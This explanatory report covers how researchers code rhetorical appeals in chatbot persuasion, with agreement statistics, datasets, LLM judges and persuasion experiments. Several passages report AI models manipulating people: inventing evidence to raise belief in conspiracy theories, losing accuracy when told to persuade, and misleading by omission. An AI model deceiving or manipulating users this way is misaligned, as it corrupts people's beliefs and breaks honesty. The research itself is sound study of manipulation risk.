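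To prove a breach of the Act, a regulator must therefore show that a faulty process caused a harmful outcome. Neither a count of cues nor a shift in belief would be enough without evidence of how the cues led to the shift. The ban doesn't single out emotion, so it could cover an argument built on invented figures as easily as an appeal to fear.

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that companies signing its safety chapter must assess in their most capable models, alongside chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The concern is that someone could use a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Efficacy matters more than propensity here, because a model that rarely manipulates unprompted could still be dangerous if it does so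 very well on request.

AI companies treat manipulation differently in their safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google has added an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. According to King, it is meant to track models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Google has tested Gemini 3 Pro using the methods from its nine experiments.

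OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the list of capabilities that its Preparedness Framework tracks in April 2025. It said it would address the risk through its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour instead. Anthropic left persuasion out of the commitments in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, saying that people did not yet understand the capability well enough. The weak agreement between Google DeepMind's experts, ordinary raters and LLM judge partly supports that reason.

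## Turning the appeals into labels that coders can agree on

Google DeepMind's experts, ordinary raters and LLM judge agreed poorly about manipulative cues, even with a written definition of each. Anyone who wants to count appeals faces the same difficulty. They need a coding scheme, which is a set of labels with written rules for applying them to text. Besides defining logos, ethos and pathos, they must decide how much text to label at once, whether a passage can have several labels, whether to record how strong an appeal is, who does the coding, and how to settle disagreements.

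### How much text gets a label

These choices can change the result greatly. With one label per sentence, the flu message contains one sentence each of ethos, logos, pathos and kairos, though the datasets described below leave kairos out. If the rules allow several labels, the sentence about the father's illness also counts as logos because it gives a reason to take flu seriously, and so does the last sentence because it uses the deadline as a reason to ring today. A coder who labels the whole turn would find ethos, logos and pathos in it or, if only one label is allowed, would probably choose logos because of the trial.

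| What the coder labels | Labels allowed | Logos | Ethos | Pathos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence | One | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Each sentence | Several | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Whole turn | One | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Whole turn | Several | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

Large units also make rare appeals look common. Suppose the chatbot wrote ten replies of four sentences each and appealed to emotion in only one sentence, the one that mentioned the father. Pathos would appear in 2.5% of its sentences, 10% of its turns and 100% of its conversations.

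The same thing happens in real data. *Give Me More Feedback* (Carlile, Gurrapadi and colleagues, 2018) labelled the appeals in 102 student essays. Under its rules, an essay's main claim was labelled with every appeal found in its supporting claims. Logos appeared in 54% of the supporting claims and 98% of the main claims. Pathos appeared in 10% of the supporting claims and 36% of the main claims.

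Some researchers label argument components, meaning claims and the premises offered for them. This keeps greetings and asides out of the count, but coders first have to agree on which parts of a message belong to the argument. The flu message never states its conclusion, that the user should get vaccinated. A coder might also skip "I gain nothing" because it doesn't directly support that conclusion, and the appeal to ethos would then go uncounted.

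Duthie's *Ethos Guidelines* uses the sentence as the unit for labeling British parliamentary debates, because coders need that much context to see whether a remark supports or attacks someone. Often they need more. One social media user wrote, "I'm sure they are fully and happily aware of the consequences!", and a coder who sees only that sentence may miss the sarcasm. For chatbot conversations, coders should probably see the whole conversation but label each sentence, since researchers can later combine sentence labels into a label for each turn but can't recover them from a turn's label.

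### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest way to compare two coders is to have them label the same texts separately and count how often they give the same answer. But if nearly every text contains an appeal, coders who hardly read the texts would still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

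Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 indicate moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial agreement.

Suppose two coders read 100 turns written by a chatbot. Both mark logos in 92 of them, each marks it alone in 3, and neither marks it in the last 2. They agree on 94 turns, so observed agreement is 0.94. Each coder used the label in 95 turns. By chance, both would mark logos in 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of turns and both would leave it out in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so expected chance agreement is 0.905. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. If each coder had marked logos in half the turns and they had still agreed on 94, kappa would have been 0.88.

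The low kappa reflects a real weakness. At least one coder thought 8 of the turns had no logos, and the coders agreed on only 2 of those. They can reliably recognise logos but not its absence. This will often matter with chatbots, because a model asked to persuade someone is likely to give some reason in nearly every reply. Researchers can help by publishing all four counts along with kappa. They could also label smaller units, or ask what kind of reason a reply gives instead of whether it gives one.

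In an extreme case, Carlile and colleagues' essay coders scored a perfect 1 on Krippendorff's alpha for logos in main claims. The researchers explain that the coders had marked every main claim as logos. Chance agreement was therefore also 100%, and kappa would have been undefined, because its formula would have divided zero by zero. The perfect score doesn't show that the coders could tell logos from its absence. They also scored 1 for ethos, but ethos appeared in only 9 of the 567 supporting claims in the whole set, so that result depends on very few cases.

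### Datasets from 2012 to 2024

Higgins and Walker (2012), in *Ethos, logos, pathos*, interpreted a handful of social and environmental reports from three New Zealand companies, using the three appeals to show how the reports portrayed business as responsible and sustainable. The computer scientists who took up the appeals next wanted labels consistent enough to train software, so they wrote narrower rules and measured agreement between coders.

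Duthie, Budzynska and Reed (2016), in *Mining Ethos in Political Debate*, labelled only ethos. They marked where speakers in 60 House of Commons transcripts supported or attacked the credibility of a person or organisation, and found 179 supports and 560 attacks. Two coders labelled a tenth of the material. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67 on whether a passage concerned someone's ethos and 0.95 on whether it was a support or an attack. The scheme excluded statements in which speakers vouched for themselves, which they regarded as a fallacy. "I gain nothing whatever you decide" would therefore get no label, though Aristotle would have called it ethos.

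*Analyzing the Semantic Types of Claims and Premises* (Hidey, Musi and colleagues, 2017) covers all three appeals in 78 discussions from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to talk them out of an opinion. Students first marked the claims and premises. Crowd workers, who earned five cents per item, then read each premise beside a claim and chose one to three appeals for it. They labelled one premise, that people who help a country worse off than their own can still be patriots, as both logos and pathos. Logos appeared in 44% of sentences, pathos in 29% and ethos in 3%.

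Hidey and colleagues report an alpha of 0.73 for agreement on the appeals. They calculated it by comparing their most expert coder with the majority vote of the crowd workers. Because a vote reduces the effect of individual mistakes, two workers chosen at random would probably have agreed less. An earlier study by Habernal and Gurevych found only low agreement on pathos.

*Ethos and Pathos in Online Group Discussions* (Gajewska, Konat and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest of these datasets, PolarIs, which was built from 15,588 sentences posted on Reddit and Twitter about vaccines, climate change and the 2016 American election. For ethos, coders decided whether a sentence mentioned a person or group favourably or unfavourably. For pathos, they decided whether the writer was trying to make the audience feel something, and whether that feeling was positive or negative.

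| Dataset | Unit | Agreement on whether the appeal is present |
|---|---|---|
| Duthie and colleagues | Part of a sentence | Ethos 0.67 (kappa) |
| Hidey and colleagues | Premise | All three together 0.73 (alpha) |
| Carlile and colleagues | Supporting claim | Logos 0.84, ethos 1, pathos 0.64 (alpha) |
| PolarIs | Sentence | Ethos 0.67, pathos 0.34 (kappa) |

Pathos appeared in 31% of the sentences in PolarIs, so its low kappa of 0.34 is not a result of the label being too common or too rare. If both coders used the label about that often, this kappa means that they agreed on roughly 72% of sentences, when chance alone would have produced 57%. The researchers suggest that ethos is easier to label because the sentence usually mentions the person under attack, while pathos requires coders to imagine an audience. Their coders also confused the feelings a writer expressed with the feelings the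 writer was trying to cause. For instance, they disagreed about someone who wrote of hating other people's excuses for inaction. Once coders agreed that an appeal was present, they agreed much more closely on whether it was positive or negative, with kappas of 0.88 for ethos and 0.71 for pathos.

### Strength, coders and disputes

These schemes record whether an appeal is present but not how strong it is, so a passing mention of a sick parent counts the same as a page about the deathbed. A rating scale would capture the difference, but it needs another measure of agreement, because ordinary kappa treats scores of 1 and 2 as being as far apart as scores of 1 and 5. *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about manipulation and persuasion among teenagers, uses a weighted kappa for such ratings. The penalty grows with the square of the distance between scores, so a three-point disagreement is penalized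 nine times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. Where coders may choose several labels, *IMPACTeen* divides the number of labels both coders chose by the number at least one of them chose. If one coder marks the sentence about the father as pathos and the other marks it as pathos and logos, the result is 0.5.

The strength of an appeal may be hard to agree on however researchers measure it. For *PVP* (2025), a dataset of persuasive images, raters scored persuasiveness from 0 to 10. Their average kappa was −0.027, slightly worse than chance, and it stayed close to zero when the researchers grouped the scores into three levels. People differ in what persuades them, so even careful raters can disagree. Coders judging the strength of an appeal could easily report their own reactions instead, so it is safer to start by coding only whether the appeal is present.

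Agreement also depends on who the coders are. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports alphas from 0.218 to 0.753 for batches of text coded under the same guidelines, and the variation came mainly from differences in who coded each batch rather than in the text. A new team therefore can't assume it will match a published agreement score by using the same guidelines. Merging three labels into two raised agreement in every batch.

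Coders may sometimes disagree because they have different but sensible ideas of what a label means. In *ARGUS* (2026), coders decided whether online comments told a story, and their kappa was 0.40. The researchers then sorted the coders into two groups by how well they agreed with each other. Kappa within the groups rose to 0.50 and 0.61, which the researchers take as evidence of two perspectives. But grouping coders by agreement will raise kappa within the groups even if their differences are random. The evidence would be stronger if agreement within the same groups was also higher on a new set of comments.

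Researchers usually want one final label for each passage, and they settle disagreements in various ways. For part of PolarIs, two non-experts coded everything and an expert decided where they disagreed. Hidey and colleagues took a majority vote. Carlile and colleagues had their two coders discuss 30 essays and then split the other 72 between them, so most of the essays had only one coder. Discussion can change the labels, as it may have done in Ahmadi's groups of students. Researchers should calculate agreement before settling disagreements, and should keep the original labels, because coders may have disagreed about a sentence because it makes two appeals.

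### Testing the labels on new text

Gajewska, Budzynska and colleagues (2026) used PolarIs as training data in *How Ethos and Pathos Appeals Resonate in Reader Interpretations of Social Media*, which studies whether appeals remain when readers put a message into their own words. They used an existing dataset, OrigamIM, with 2,018 sentences from Change My View and 9,851 readers' interpretations of them. Labelling all of this by hand would have cost too much, so they used two language models. They trained RoBERTa, a small model, on PolarIs, and gave written instructions to Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model from Google.

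The researchers report that human coders of PolarIs reached kappas of 0.78 for ethos and 0.53 for pathos. The 2024 paper gives two kappas for each appeal, one for whether it was present and one for whether it was positive or negative, and the reported figures match their averages. If the figures are those averages, they overstate how reliable PolarIs is for anyone who only wants to count appeals. For pathos, the relevant figure would be the kappa for presence, which is 0.34.

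Two experts then labelled 100 texts from OrigamIM under the PolarIs guidelines. They agreed on 71% of the ethos labels and 69% of the pathos labels, with kappas of 0.5 and 0.4. The researchers reasonably point out that some labels were rare in this small sample, which tends to lower kappa, but the experts still disagreed on about three in ten labels.

The study measures how well the models did with a score called F1, which combines precision and recall. For ethos, precision is the share of the model's ethos labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the real cases of ethos that it finds:

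F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 50 texts contain ethos, and a model marks 40 texts as ethos, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.67. With several labels, researchers often calculate F1 for each and average the scores. A very common label can also inflate F1. If 95% of turns contain logos, a model that marks every turn as logos gets an F1 of 0.97 for that label.

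The researchers tested both models on PolarIs sentences held back from training, on the 100 texts from OrigamIM, and on a third dataset. Sosnowski, Modzelewski and colleagues (2024) created the third dataset in *EU DisinfoTest* to test whether language models can recognise disinformation. They asked GPT-4 to rewrite 300 short narratives, half credible and half disinformation, to emphasise logos, ethos or pathos. Experts discarded any versions that didn't use the appeal effectively.

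| F1 score | Ethos, RoBERTa | Ethos, Gemini 2.5 | Pathos, RoBERTa | Pathos, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolarIs, three labels | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| OrigamIM, three labels | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| PolarIs, two labels | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| EU DisinfoTest, two labels | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The three-label scheme uses positive, negative and neutral, and the two-label scheme uses present and absent. With the same two labels, RoBERTa scored 0.93 for ethos on PolarIs but only 0.64 on EU DisinfoTest. Gajewska and colleagues attribute the gap to how the datasets define ethos. PolarIs defines it as praise or criticism of other people, while EU DisinfoTest defines it as the writer's own authority, including that of any sources cited.

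That must explain part of the fall, but probably not all of it. The two datasets define pathos in much the same way, yet RoBERTa's score for pathos fell even further, from 0.90 to 0.54. Its ethos score also fell, to 0.64, on the texts from OrigamIM, which the experts had labelled under the PolarIs rules. RoBERTa seems to have learned patterns peculiar to the PolarIs discussions as well as the definition of ethos. It is also unclear which texts the researchers used. They report 1,344 examples of each appeal in EU DisinfoTest, but Sosnowski and colleagues list 1,344 texts in total, with only 153 for ethos and 238 for pathos.

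For the main analysis, Gajewska and colleagues combined the two models' labels. Readers' interpretations had the same ethos label as the original sentence in 74% of cases and the same pathos label in 70%, so the researchers say that interpretations diverge about 30% of the time. Every interpretation matched the original on both appeals for only 16% of sentences. Readers interpreted neutral sentences more consistently than those that made an appeal. For example, one writer described the Juneteenth holiday as a celebration of "the white spirit". The models labelled the sentence as positive for both appeals, but one reader restated the idea neutrally and another called it bizarre. The labels also had a small association with readers' attitudes to the writer. On a five-point scale, readers rated the writers of sentences with positive pathos 0.37 points higher than the writers of neutral ones.

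The 30% figure includes the models' mistakes as well as real changes in meaning. The two experts, reading the same words, gave different pathos labels to 31% of texts, so labelling error could account for much of the divergence. When the researchers examined a selection of cases by hand, the most common explanation, at 29%, was that readers had turned a first-person opinion into a report of what the author thinks. This rewording can change the label even if the reader understood the appeal. Human coders would need to label a random sample of sentences and their interpretations to find out how much of the 30% reflects real changes in meaning.

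### Language models as coders

An LLM judge needs no training examples and can label thousands of conversations in a day, then relabel them all if the researchers change a definition. On PolarIs, Gemini did much worse than RoBERTa, but it did better on the new texts from OrigamIM, perhaps because it was following a definition, while RoBERTa had learned from one set of discussions. Newer models may do better than Gemini 2.5, which dates from 2025. But if two experts disagree about three texts in ten, no judge can match both of them on those texts, and a higher score may only mean that the judge's labels are closer to one expert's.

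Appeals can also distort a judge's other decisions. Sosnowski and colleagues asked eight language models to tell disinformation from credible narratives. On average, the models recognised 95% of the plain disinformation but only 68% of the versions rewritten to emphasise ethos. Mixtral, an open model, fell from 98% to 27%, and GPT-4o from 96% to 83%. The ethos versions were also about three times as long as the plain ones, which may have made them look more credible. Even so, researchers who want a judge to label both appeals and manipulation should request each label separately and check whether the judge misses more manipulation in messages that appeal to authority.

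Before relying on a judge, researchers should have at least two people independently label a random sample of the text they want to study, using the same definitions, unit and context as the judge. The sample has to include difficult cases, since Google DeepMind's judge did far worse on those than on clear examples. For each appeal, researchers can then compare how often the judge agrees with each person and how often the people agree with each other. Running the judge twice can't replace this comparison, because it can make the same mistake both times.

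If the study compares several models, the researchers also need to check that the judge is equally accurate on each. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports on an Estonian benchmark of sixty models in which Claude Opus 4.5 judged the answers and Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. Disinformation experts had validated the judge, and the Claude models may have deserved their scores. But a judge might favour answers that resemble its own, and an overall accuracy figure could hide this.

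Researchers can also use validation figures to correct the final count. Suppose a judge marks pathos in 200 of 1,000 replies, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.6. About 150 of those labels are correct, and they make up 60% of the true total, so about 250 replies contain pathos. The correction works only if the validation sample resembles the rest of the data, because precision falls when an appeal is rarer.

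None of these checks can show that the coders understand the appeals correctly. Coders who all marked numbers as logos and stories as pathos could agree perfectly and still make the mistake that Fox warns against.

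## Logos: what a label for reasoning records and misses

Coders can all correctly agree that a message contains logos even if the model invented every figure in it. Anyone using the label to study manipulation therefore needs to know whether it means that the message looks like an argument, that the conclusion follows from the premises, that the premises are true, or that the model selected the evidence fairly.

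### One trial, four arguments

Suppose the trial report in the flu example describes 2,000 people, half of them vaccinated. Twenty people in the vaccinated group caught flu, compared with 40 in the other group, and nobody in either group went to hospital. The chatbot could have written any of these sentences:

| Sentence | Stated facts true? | Conclusion follows from them? | Fair selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
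| The vaccinated group caught flu half as often, so the vaccine probably lowers your risk. | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| The vaccinated group caught flu a tenth as often, so the vaccine probably lowers your risk. | No | Yes | Mostly |
| The vaccinated group caught flu half as often, so you won't catch it this winter. | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Nobody in the vaccinated group went to hospital, so the vaccine will probably keep you out of hospital. | Yes | Only if some of the others did | No |

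All four would normally count as logos. The first two differ in only one figure, and a coder who hasn't read the trial report can't tell which one is false.

The sentence about hospital contains no false statement, but it misleads because readers will assume that some unvaccinated people did go to hospital, just as Aristotle's audience could work out that Dorieus had won a crown. An enthymeme can therefore deceive through a premise that the audience supplies.

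The chatbot can select facts more or less fairly. It could truthfully say "half as often" or "two fewer cases per hundred people", which sounds much less impressive. A strict coder might want it to give both.

Most coding schemes record only whether a message looks like an argument. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) marks logos as present if a reply uses logical argument, factual evidence, statistics or causal reasoning. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) scores logos from 0 to 2, treats words such as "because" and "therefore" as cues, and excludes unexplained opinions. *Persuasion Index* (2026), which groups fifteen text features under the three appeals, warns that its logos cues "do not verify factual accuracy". This limit is reasonable for software that reads only the message, as long as nobody treats a high logos score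 as a sign of honesty.

### Students against GPT-4

Other researchers include some of the stricter criteria in the same score, which makes the result hard to interpret. *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (Wu, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) compares the "evidence cards" that American college students prepare for debates with cards that a GPT-4 model made from the same texts. To make a card, a student takes a published text, underlines the key points, highlights the words to read aloud, and writes a short summary called a tag. The researchers chose 30 student cards at random, 16 for the motion and 14 against. They call the model GPT-4-turbo in one place and GPT-4o in another, but either is far behind the models of 2026.

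They scored each card from 0 to 2 for each appeal. The students did significantly better on logos, and there was no significant difference on ethos or pathos. The researchers also recorded whether each card had certain narrower features, three of which belonged to logos:

| Feature | Student cards | Model's cards |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect reasoning | 97% | 37% |
| Factual knowledge | 20% | 47% |
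| Statistics | 17% | 17% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the students were better at logical reasoning. If they had defined logos as the use of facts, the model would have ranked higher, and if they had counted only statistics, the two would have tied.

The overall score also depends on how accurately a card represents its source. A card scores 0 if its summary is inaccurate, its tag contradicts the source and its evidence doesn't support the motion. It can score 1 if the summary is accurate, even if it contains fallacies or exaggerates the evidence, but it must be free of fallacies to score 2. A low score could therefore mean that the summary is inaccurate or that the reasoning is poor. The score doesn't depend on whether the source is right, so a faithful summary without fallacies could get full marks even if the article it summarizes is mistaken.

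Length may explain part of the gap. The students' passages for reading aloud averaged 67 words and the model's averaged 24, which left the model less room to spell out causes. Wu and colleagues give no figure for agreement between coders. The study covers only 30 cards on one debate motion, so it is better evidence about the definition of logos than about whether people reason better than machines.

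### Facts are the main route

The definition matters because language models seem to persuade people mainly through arguments full of facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models argue with British adults about 707 political issues in more than 91,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight prompts.

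A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. It moved opinion by 10.6 points when told to focus on facts and evidence, more than with any other prompt. Two well-known techniques did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

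The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the number of claims also predicted success among human persuaders.

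These figures do not prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for facts might also make a model sound more confident or better organised. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.76, but its interval was wide, from 0.05 to 0.99.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, instead removed facts from their chatbots' arguments. The chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, put the American effect at two to three points on a 100-point scale, more than political advertising usually achieves. About a third of that effect remained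 a month later.

In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some of the chatbots not to use facts. They measured persuasion as the difference between people who had talked to a chatbot arguing for one candidate and those who had talked to one arguing for the other, so the figure combines the effects of both. In Canada the difference fell from 10.0 points with the usual prompt to 4.2 with the instruction not to use facts, and in Poland it fell from 9.9 to 2.2.

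However, the ban covered not only facts but also rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking and every other strategy based on reasons. The experiment therefore shows that logos as a whole matters a great deal, but not how much of the effect comes from facts and how much from reasoning. Some logos probably remained despite the ban. One Canadian chatbot, forbidden to use facts, compared the economy to a ship in turbulent waters and Mark Carney to its seasoned captain, which Aristotle might have called an argument from example.

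*Just the Facts* (2026) found a similar result for conspiracy theories. A chatbot that offered relevant facts and counterarguments, but was not instructed to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one that was instructed to persuade. Chatbots that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument reduced belief far less.

### Persuasive facts are often wrong

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of the claims with a language model that could search the web. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, it rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate. But the information prompt, which made models more persuasive, also made some of them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that prompt and 78% with the others.

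The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Such a system would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Inaccurate claims would therefore rise from about one per conversation to between six and seven, but accurate claims would also rise, from about five to between 15 and 16.

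Participants seem to have responded to the amount of apparent evidence, whether or not it was true. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

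Two chatbots can follow the same instructions about evidence and still differ greatly in accuracy. Lin and colleagues told their American chatbots to be fact-based whichever candidate they supported, but the statements for Donald Trump scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy than those for Kamala Harris. The fact-checker was again a language model, and a panel of Democrats and Republicans agreed on average with its verdict on each of the 80 statements they reviewed.

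Even an accuracy score can reflect what a passage leaves out as well as whether its claims are true, and it can still miss a weak inference. One chatbot wrote that Trump had promised not to cut Social Security and Medicare. The fact-checker accepted this as accurate but gave the passage 75 out of 100, partly because it left out his earlier openness to cuts. Another passage cited a survey on what Americans expect of women presidents while arguing that Harris would be an honest leader. It scored 100, although public expectations of women presidents are poor evidence that a particular candidate is honest.

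### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If people respond to apparent evidence, a model should be able to argue them into false beliefs as well as out of them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then talked to a model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

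The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. In the third, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief change, arguing for | Belief change, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
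| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them, though very large changes in belief were more common toward disbelief. In the first experiment, 16% of participants who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. Participants still rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, giving them 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the arguments against. They may have been generous because they had chosen theories they found partly believable, but their ratings are a reason not to use readers' impressions to measure the quality of an argument.

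The instruction to be accurate cut the model's success at promoting theories by roughly two thirds and had no significant effect on its success at refuting them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not really try, and it often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Even when the model did promote the theory, it was only 64% as effective as the standard version, so accurate evidence made the false side harder to argue, but not impossible.

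The fourth experiment allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Among the three that complied, Claude raised belief the most and had the smallest share of false claims, at 41%, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result fits the finding of Hackenburg and colleagues that lies add little to a message already full of apparent evidence.

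### Does more logos mean less manipulation?

Textbooks like those in Moon's survey warn about pathos, so a student who learned the appeals from them could easily infer that the more logos a message contains, the less manipulative it is.

In the conspiracy experiments, conversations with the standard model contained an average of 12.6 substantive, checkable claims about the theory, and those with the model told to be accurate contained 12.0. Costello and colleagues did not label appeals, but a count of logos would probably have been almost the same in both conditions. It would therefore have missed the effect of the accuracy instruction, which reduced the share of false claims in conversations promoting a theory by about three quarters.

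One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. The persuasion worked through logos, and it should count as manipulation under any definition that includes trickery.

One could argue more narrowly that a message is less manipulative if its evidence is true and the listener can inspect it. A user given a trial figure can look it up, ask what the comparison group was, and reject the conclusion. Offering such evidence treats the user as someone who can judge reasons. Vargiu and Nai draw a similarly hopeful lesson from the election experiments, where people were most open to persuasion by a polite chatbot that used evidence.

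Several results support this defence. When facts were removed, the election chatbots' remaining statements scored almost five points lower for accuracy in Canada, with no clear change in Poland. Specific false claims can also be corrected. After the conspiracy conversations, a second chatbot rebutted the false claims one by one, and belief fell below its starting level. The chemtrails participant's belief ended at 10%.

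Persuasion by evidence doesn't seem to depend on hiding the intent to persuade either, though this may vary with the subject. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the chatbot would try to persuade them made no detectable difference to its effect. On political issues, however, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing this intent reduced persuasion.

Being able to check a claim protects people only if someone checks it. In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers arranged the correction, so the participants did not discover the errors themselves. Checking everything would also take too long. The political conversations run by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted nine minutes on average. If a user needed two minutes per claim, the 22 claims from a maximally persuasive system would take 44 minutes to check. The problem may be growing, since a newer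 chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* made 2.01 checkable claims per message, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study.

A user doesn't have to check everything to become suspicious. If 7 of 22 claims are false, checking three at random will turn up at least one false claim about 70% of the time:

1 − (15/22 × 14/21 × 13/20) ≈ 0.70

Spot checks are therefore a fairly good defence against a model that invents a lot, but they do much less against one that misleads with true statements. In Costello and colleagues' first three experiments, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting conspiracy theories. The researchers compare this to paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. A user could check every sentence in such a conversation and find little wrong, because the model misleads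 by leaving things out.

Readers can catch a false claim if they can inspect the evidence, but the narrower defence also needs the evidence to be fairly selected. A standard logos label doesn't record whether it was. Researchers can add separate labels, as *Machine Bullshit* (2025) does by distinguishing paltering from claims made without evidence. To apply them, coders have to know which facts a fair message would have included. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for distortion in text based on facts, builds each scenario from evidence statements that the researchers have reviewed, which makes omissions easier to spot. A coder would need only the trial report to judge the flu message, but there is no list of relevant facts for a conversation about immigration or taxes, and two careful coders could disagree about what a fair list would contain.

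## Ethos: credibility when the speaker is a language model

A user who can't check 22 claims has to decide whether to trust the chatbot that made them. That trust is ethos, but researchers have used the label for at least five different things. The flu chatbot could have written an example of each:

| What counts as ethos | Example | Also logos? |
|---|---|---|
| A claim about the speaker | "I gain nothing whatever you decide." | Only if it supports another claim |
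| The manner of the speech | "Only 60 people in the trial caught flu, so the real benefit could be larger or smaller." | Yes, it reasons about the evidence |
| Praise or criticism of someone else | "The blogger who told you to skip the vaccine sells vitamin pills." | Yes, as a reason to doubt his advice |
| Authority borrowed from an expert or institution | "Your own doctor recommends it." | Yes, as expert opinion |
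| Reputation from before the speech | "I was right about your rash in March." | Yes, as evidence of accuracy |

Reputation persuades even if the chatbot never mentions it, because a user who remembers the rash will probably trust the next answer more. Aristotle would have counted neither reputation nor the doctor's advice as ethos. Modern coding schemes define ethos differently than he did, and the differences between the schemes help explain why a model trained on PolarIs did badly on EU DisinfoTest.

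An appeal can correctly be coded as both ethos and logos, because a speaker's credibility can be evidence for a claim. A doctor's recommendation is evidence that the vaccine is worth having, since doctors usually know more about vaccines than their patients do. The blogger's business is a reason to doubt his advice, though it doesn't affect whether the vaccine works.

### Wisdom, virtue and goodwill in a machine

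Aristotle's three qualities don't transfer to a model equally well. In *Towards an Ethos of Machines*, Hinton (2025) sorts the sources of a machine's credibility into three groups. The first group contains sources much the same as a person's, such as access to the relevant facts. Sources in the second are "parasitic" on human speech. For example, a local accent suggests that a human speaker comes from nearby and may share the listener's interests, but a machine has that accent only because its makers chose it. The third group applies only to machines and includes the reliability of the hardware and the manufacturer's intentions.

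On this account, a model can have something like practical wisdom, because it can know what the trial found. It has virtue and goodwill only by analogy, since a machine is not a moral agent and could change its personality on request. A model can still have ethos, because Aristotle's speaker only has to seem wise, good and well-disposed. But seeming to have these qualities is weaker evidence of having them in a model than in a person. A friend who has sounded concerned for twenty years probably is concerned, because few people would keep up the pretence that long, whereas a model can very easily sound just as concerned about every user.

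People may also judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. Hinton points out that a person who admits to forgetting a fact may gain credibility. After Google's Bard chatbot made a single error about a space telescope at its launch, shares in Google's parent company fell more than 7% in one day. Yet students and lawyers have continued to submit citations that chatbots invented. Hinton suggests that the credibility users perceive in a conversation outweighs what they have heard about the machine. Henrik Skaug Sætra gives more weight to prior reputation, including the company's. Hinton replies that a carmaker's reputation means little to someone who has owned the car for years.

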